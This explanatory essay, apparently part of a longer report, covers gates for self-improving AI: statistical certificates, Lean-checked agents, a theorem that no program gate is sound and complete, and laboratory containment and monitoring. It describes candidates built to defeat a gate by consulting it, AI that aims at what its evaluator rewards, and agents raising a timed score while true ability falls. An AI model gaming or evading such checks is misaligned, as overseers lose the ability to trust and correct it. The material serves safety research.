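In their design, the system first freezes a candidate and then compares it with the current version on fresh examples. It adopts the candidate only if the results amount to a certificate, which means that they would have been very unlikely without a real improvement. The permitted probability of a wrong decision at the kth attempt is αₖ, and all these probabilities together may not exceed a total budget δ. One suitable choice is

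αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

With a budget of 5%, this allows 2.5% at the first attempt, 0.83% at the second and 0.045% at the tenth. Failed attempts count too. The first k terms add up to δ(1 − 1/(k + 1)), which never reaches δ. So the probability that the system ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%, even if it runs forever.

Smaller permitted risks require more examples. Suppose a candidate is 2 percentage points better than the current version, and the system should have a 90% chance of detecting the improvement. About 59,000 comparisons are enough at the first attempt and about 126,000 at the hundredth, according to a formula that Wu and colleagues give for one simple test. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes four times as many.

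Wu and colleagues also simulated changes to the settings of a numerical integration program, in runs of 40 rounds each. When the system adopted every change that looked better on eight examples, it adopted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the 2,000 runs with one of the error tolerances.

The guarantee covers a single fixed score and holds only if the fresh examples come from the distribution that score is defined on. It doesn't ensure that the system will find improvements. A certificate for one trained network doesn't cover the method that trained it, which might produce a worse network next time.

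Tests can also miss rare disasters. If a successor does something terrible on one input in ten million, a test with 126,000 examples has only about a 1.3% chance of including such an input. A proof that covers every input would include these rare cases.

As in the other systems, candidates may not change the gate. They cannot rewrite the evaluator, the code that issues certificates or the record of the remaining budget. Wu and colleagues say that changing any of these needs a separate argument, because a certificate issued under the old rule doesn't justify a new rule.

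### What Lean checks in a self-modifying proof agent

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* combines the Darwin Gödel Machine's approach with Lean, but Lean checks only the agent's mathematics, not its changes to itself.

A rewritten agent must first pass basic tests that confirm its code runs and returns results in the expected form. It then attempts a set of practice problems, and the fixed program outside the agent counts the problems for which Lean accepts a proof. An agent with a higher count is more likely to become a parent. When the best agent has mastered the practice problems, fixed rules replace some of them with harder ones.

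On 244 separate test problems, the first agent solved 12.7% and an agent from generation 15 solved 45.1%. In a run where the practice problems stayed the same, the best agent solved 32.0%. Progress on the test problems was uneven because the system selected agents by their results on the practice problems.

As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the only evidence that the generation-15 agent is better than an earlier one is the number of problems it has solved. The fixed program checks each of the successor's proofs when it arrives, so the parent doesn't have to trust them and doesn't meet the Löbian obstacle.

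The paper contrasts this design with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators change along with the agents. That system is for tasks that may have no fixed right answer, whereas the standard for a mathematical proof doesn't have to change.

### A program that is good only if the gate rejects it

Better tests would catch more bad changes, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and nothing else.

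In this model, agents are programs. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The gate is also a program, which takes the current agent p and a candidate q and always stops with an answer. The gate is sound if it accepts only candidates that score higher than p, and complete if it accepts all such candidates.

Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. The candidate q works like this:

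1. It runs the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete.

The argument works whether the gate uses a test suite, a learned reward model or a search for proofs. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first theorem is close to Henry Rice's 1953 theorem, which implies that no program can decide such questions for all programs. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate by consulting it. They compare this candidate to an AI that learns what its evaluator rewards and aims for that.

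Making the gate random doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the wrong answer with probability at most one third. A deterministic program could work through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the theorem rules out.

Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to build, but q still exists, and a parent can learn about the gate from the gate's past decisions. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that relies on a person's decision, because such a gate is not a program.

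### Picking one improvement from a list

A gate cannot judge every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues prove that it also cannot meet a weaker requirement, which is to pick an improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. This holds even if the gate can read the code of the program that writes the list.

Suppose the first proposal is a program r that runs the gate on this same list, then outputs 0 if the gate picks r and 1 otherwise. Every other proposal is a copy of p, so none of them is an improvement. If the gate picks r, then r outputs 0 and is no improvement either. If the gate picks nothing, r outputs 1, and the gate has missed an improvement.

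Both proofs rely on a candidate that has time to run the gate, and a time limit prevents that. Suppose the score is 1 only if a program outputs 1 within T steps. Suppose also that the gate considers a fixed number of proposals and limits how long the program that writes them can spend on each. The gate can then run every candidate for T steps and pick the first that scores higher than p. It picks only improvements by this score, and it finds one if any of the proposals that arrive in time is an improvement.

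This gate uses up to T steps on each candidate, so a candidate that tried to run it would need more than T steps, run out of time and score 0.

Moser and colleagues also formalized these three theorems in Lean.

### How the measured score can rise while the true score falls

The time limit makes a reliable gate possible, but only for the score with the time limit. Suppose there are six tasks. The measured score is the number that an agent completes correctly within the limit, and the true score is the number that it completes correctly in the end. This is a small case of a construction by Moser and colleagues:

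| Version | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three updates speeds up one task and ruins another. The gate accepts them all because each one does raise the measured score. By the end, the agent can do half of what it could do at the start.

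This can happen without anyone cheating. An agent might, for example, become quicker by giving up earlier on hard problems, which doesn't involve self-reference. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

The Statistical Gödel Machine has the same weakness if its score includes a time limit. Its certificates would correctly show that the measured score improved at every step.

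### How this differs from Löb's theorem

Moser's theorem is about what a program can decide, while Löb's is about what a theory can prove about its own proofs. A gate that requires proofs avoids Moser's theorem by giving up completeness. If the proof system is sound, every change the gate accepts is an improvement, but the gate fails to accept infinitely many other improvements.

Some of these improvements have no proof at all, for the same reason that a consistent theory T cannot prove the safety of a program that misbehaves only after finding a contradiction in T. If the current agent outputs 1 only after finding such a contradiction, T cannot prove that a candidate outputting 1 immediately is an improvement.

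Other candidates have a proof that is too long for the gate to find. For example, a gate might search all proofs in T of up to a million lines for one showing that the candidate outputs 1, and the candidate might be written to output 1 if and only if the gate rejects it. If T is sound, the gate finds no such proof and rejects the candidate, which then outputs 1. T can prove this by working through the candidate's run step by step, but that proof must have more than a million lines, because otherwise the gate would have found it.

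The Löbian obstacle and incompleteness also have different remedies. People can overcome the Löbian obstacle by assuming that T is sound, as they do with a fixed gate. Neither that assumption nor a stronger theory makes the gate complete. Even if a parent can tolerate missing some improvements, it still needs a reflection principle if its successor's safety depends on the successor's own proofs in T.

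Missing self-referential candidates like q matters little, because they have no practical use. A more serious problem is that a proof gate also misses successors that work better because they learned more, since nobody knows how to state and prove that kind of improvement.

### The claim has become harder to write than the proof

Until recently, a proof gate would have been impractical because people took so long to write formal proofs. In October 2026, seven Lean experts wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally. Taylor has published instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

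People still have to find out what the AI has proved. Xena gives the example of a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In this statement, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Other statements are much harder to check. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, for which the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups.

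For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although it may state and prove an intermediate result. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

For the classification, Xena cites the existence of a proof as by far the best evidence that the formal statement is right. A mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false, and then Axiom's system could not have proved it. This reasoning is much weaker for safety claims, where a mistake can make the claim easier to prove. For example, the claim might be that version 2 of the operating system never writes to the protected file under its usual name. If the file also has a second name, version 2 could destroy the file through that name and the claim would still be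 true.

Large proofs can also take a lot of memory and processing power to check. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A gate that received such a proof for every update would need similar hardware.

### What a theorem about a neural network could cover

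A trained network is a long calculation with fixed numbers, so Lean can describe it. We can then state precisely, for example, that an image classifier's answer for a certain picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. But this statement covers only that picture and slight variations of it.

One way to prove such claims is to calculate a range for the output of each artificial neuron. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, two neurons both output x, and a third subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but a proof that keeps only each neuron's range shows just that the result is between −1 and 1. Over many layers, the ranges may become too wide to be useful.

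A common type of neuron outputs 0 when its input is negative and passes the input on otherwise, and an exact proof can treat these two cases separately. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. A good method can rule out many of them together, but exact proofs still get difficult as networks grow because the number of possible combinations rises so quickly. A language model has far more than 300 neurons.

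Even unlimited computing power would not supply the formal claim to be proved. "The model never outputs this exact sentence" is easy to formalize, but "the model never misleads its user" would require a definition of misleading that covers every conversation. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, observe that AI has progressed fastest where checking is easy and automatic, as in code and mathematics. People supply the standard of success in advance in those fields, but they have no such standard for many properties they want in a successor.

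### Proving a filter instead

The designers could instead prove a theorem about a simple program between the network and the world, like the function that guarded the write queue in an earlier example. In Lean, a general version looks like this:

```lean
def guardAction {Action : Type} (ok : Action → Bool)
    (stop a : Action) : Action :=
  if ok a then a else stop

theorem guarded {Input Action : Type} (ok : Action → Bool)
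    (stop : Action) (h : ok stop = true)
    (net : Input → Action) (x : Input) :
    ok (guardAction ok stop (net x)) = true := by
  unfold guardAction
  split <;> assumption
```

The function `ok` decides whether an action is permitted, and `stop` is a harmless action that is always permitted. The filter outputs the network's action if `ok` permits it, and `stop` otherwise. The theorem is that the filter outputs only permitted actions. It holds for any `net`, including a network that nobody has trained yet.

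Today's AI systems could write and verify far more complicated filters than this. According to de Moura, the AI that wrote and verified the compression library lean-zip was a general-purpose system with no special training in theorem proving. Like a filter, the library is an ordinary program with a clear purpose.

However, the theorem is only as useful as `ok`. `ok` can protect files by comparing a file name with a list, but to vet an email it would have to determine whether the email is fraudulent, and the designers would again face the problem of defining the property. If they used a second neural network for `ok`, the theorem would guarantee only that the second network had approved every action.

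A proof about the network could in principle show that it has good qualities that no filter can add. For example, a filter can stop a network from deleting a file, but it cannot make the network give the right medical advice.

### How a laboratory reviews a new model

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher while keeping people in the self-improvement loop, according to its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026). The company currently relies on tests, containment and human judgment to review models.

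OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages of safeguards. During research, the model stays in an isolated environment without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A separate mechanism can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. When employees start to use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and watches its behavior closely. When OpenAI releases the model to the public, it adds further safeguards against misuse and misalignment.

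OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists evidence the company uses to assess risks, such as model evaluations, outside research, expert advice and monitoring after release. The list does not include formal proof. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes bringing in outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess the company's models and safeguards.

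The process does sometimes stop a model's release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the chair of the safety committee on OpenAI's board testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay.

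The tests have also missed failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that had been through the usual evaluations. When a limited number of employees used it, they saw new kinds of failure, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations. This resembles the time limit in Moser's example, since a short test can miss what a model does over a long task.

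OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured documentation of safety before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The long-term goal is a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring complex, unplanned behavior.

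### Which limit comes first

Three things can limit a system that vets its own changes: the specification, if nobody can state exactly what a good change is; the evidence, if nobody can show that a change meets the standard; and the checker's logic, if the proof would need stronger axioms than the checker has.

| System | What a change has to pass | The limit it meets first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gödel machine | A proof of higher expected utility | Specification: it needs accurate axioms about a learning system and its surroundings |
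| Darwin Gödel Machine | Programming tests | Evidence: a better score on a limited set of tasks may be luck |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | A statistical certificate | Specification: the score may leave out what matters |
| Self-modifying Lean agents | Basic tests, then a count of problems solved with Lean-checked proofs | Specification: there is no formal claim about the rewrite |
| OpenAI's review of new models | Evaluations, monitoring and human judgment | Evidence: the tests can miss failures that appear in use |

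Of existing systems, Amin's *climber* comes closest to the third limit, because its task is to extend a logical theory and Lean cannot certify a theory that is as strong as Lean's own.

A gate for the file-protecting operating system could also reach the point where the strength of its logic matters. The system's safety claim is fairly easy to state, and AI systems can increasingly write the proofs. That point would come once a version tried to replace the checker, though the gate would still face bugs in the checker and gaps in the model of the machine.
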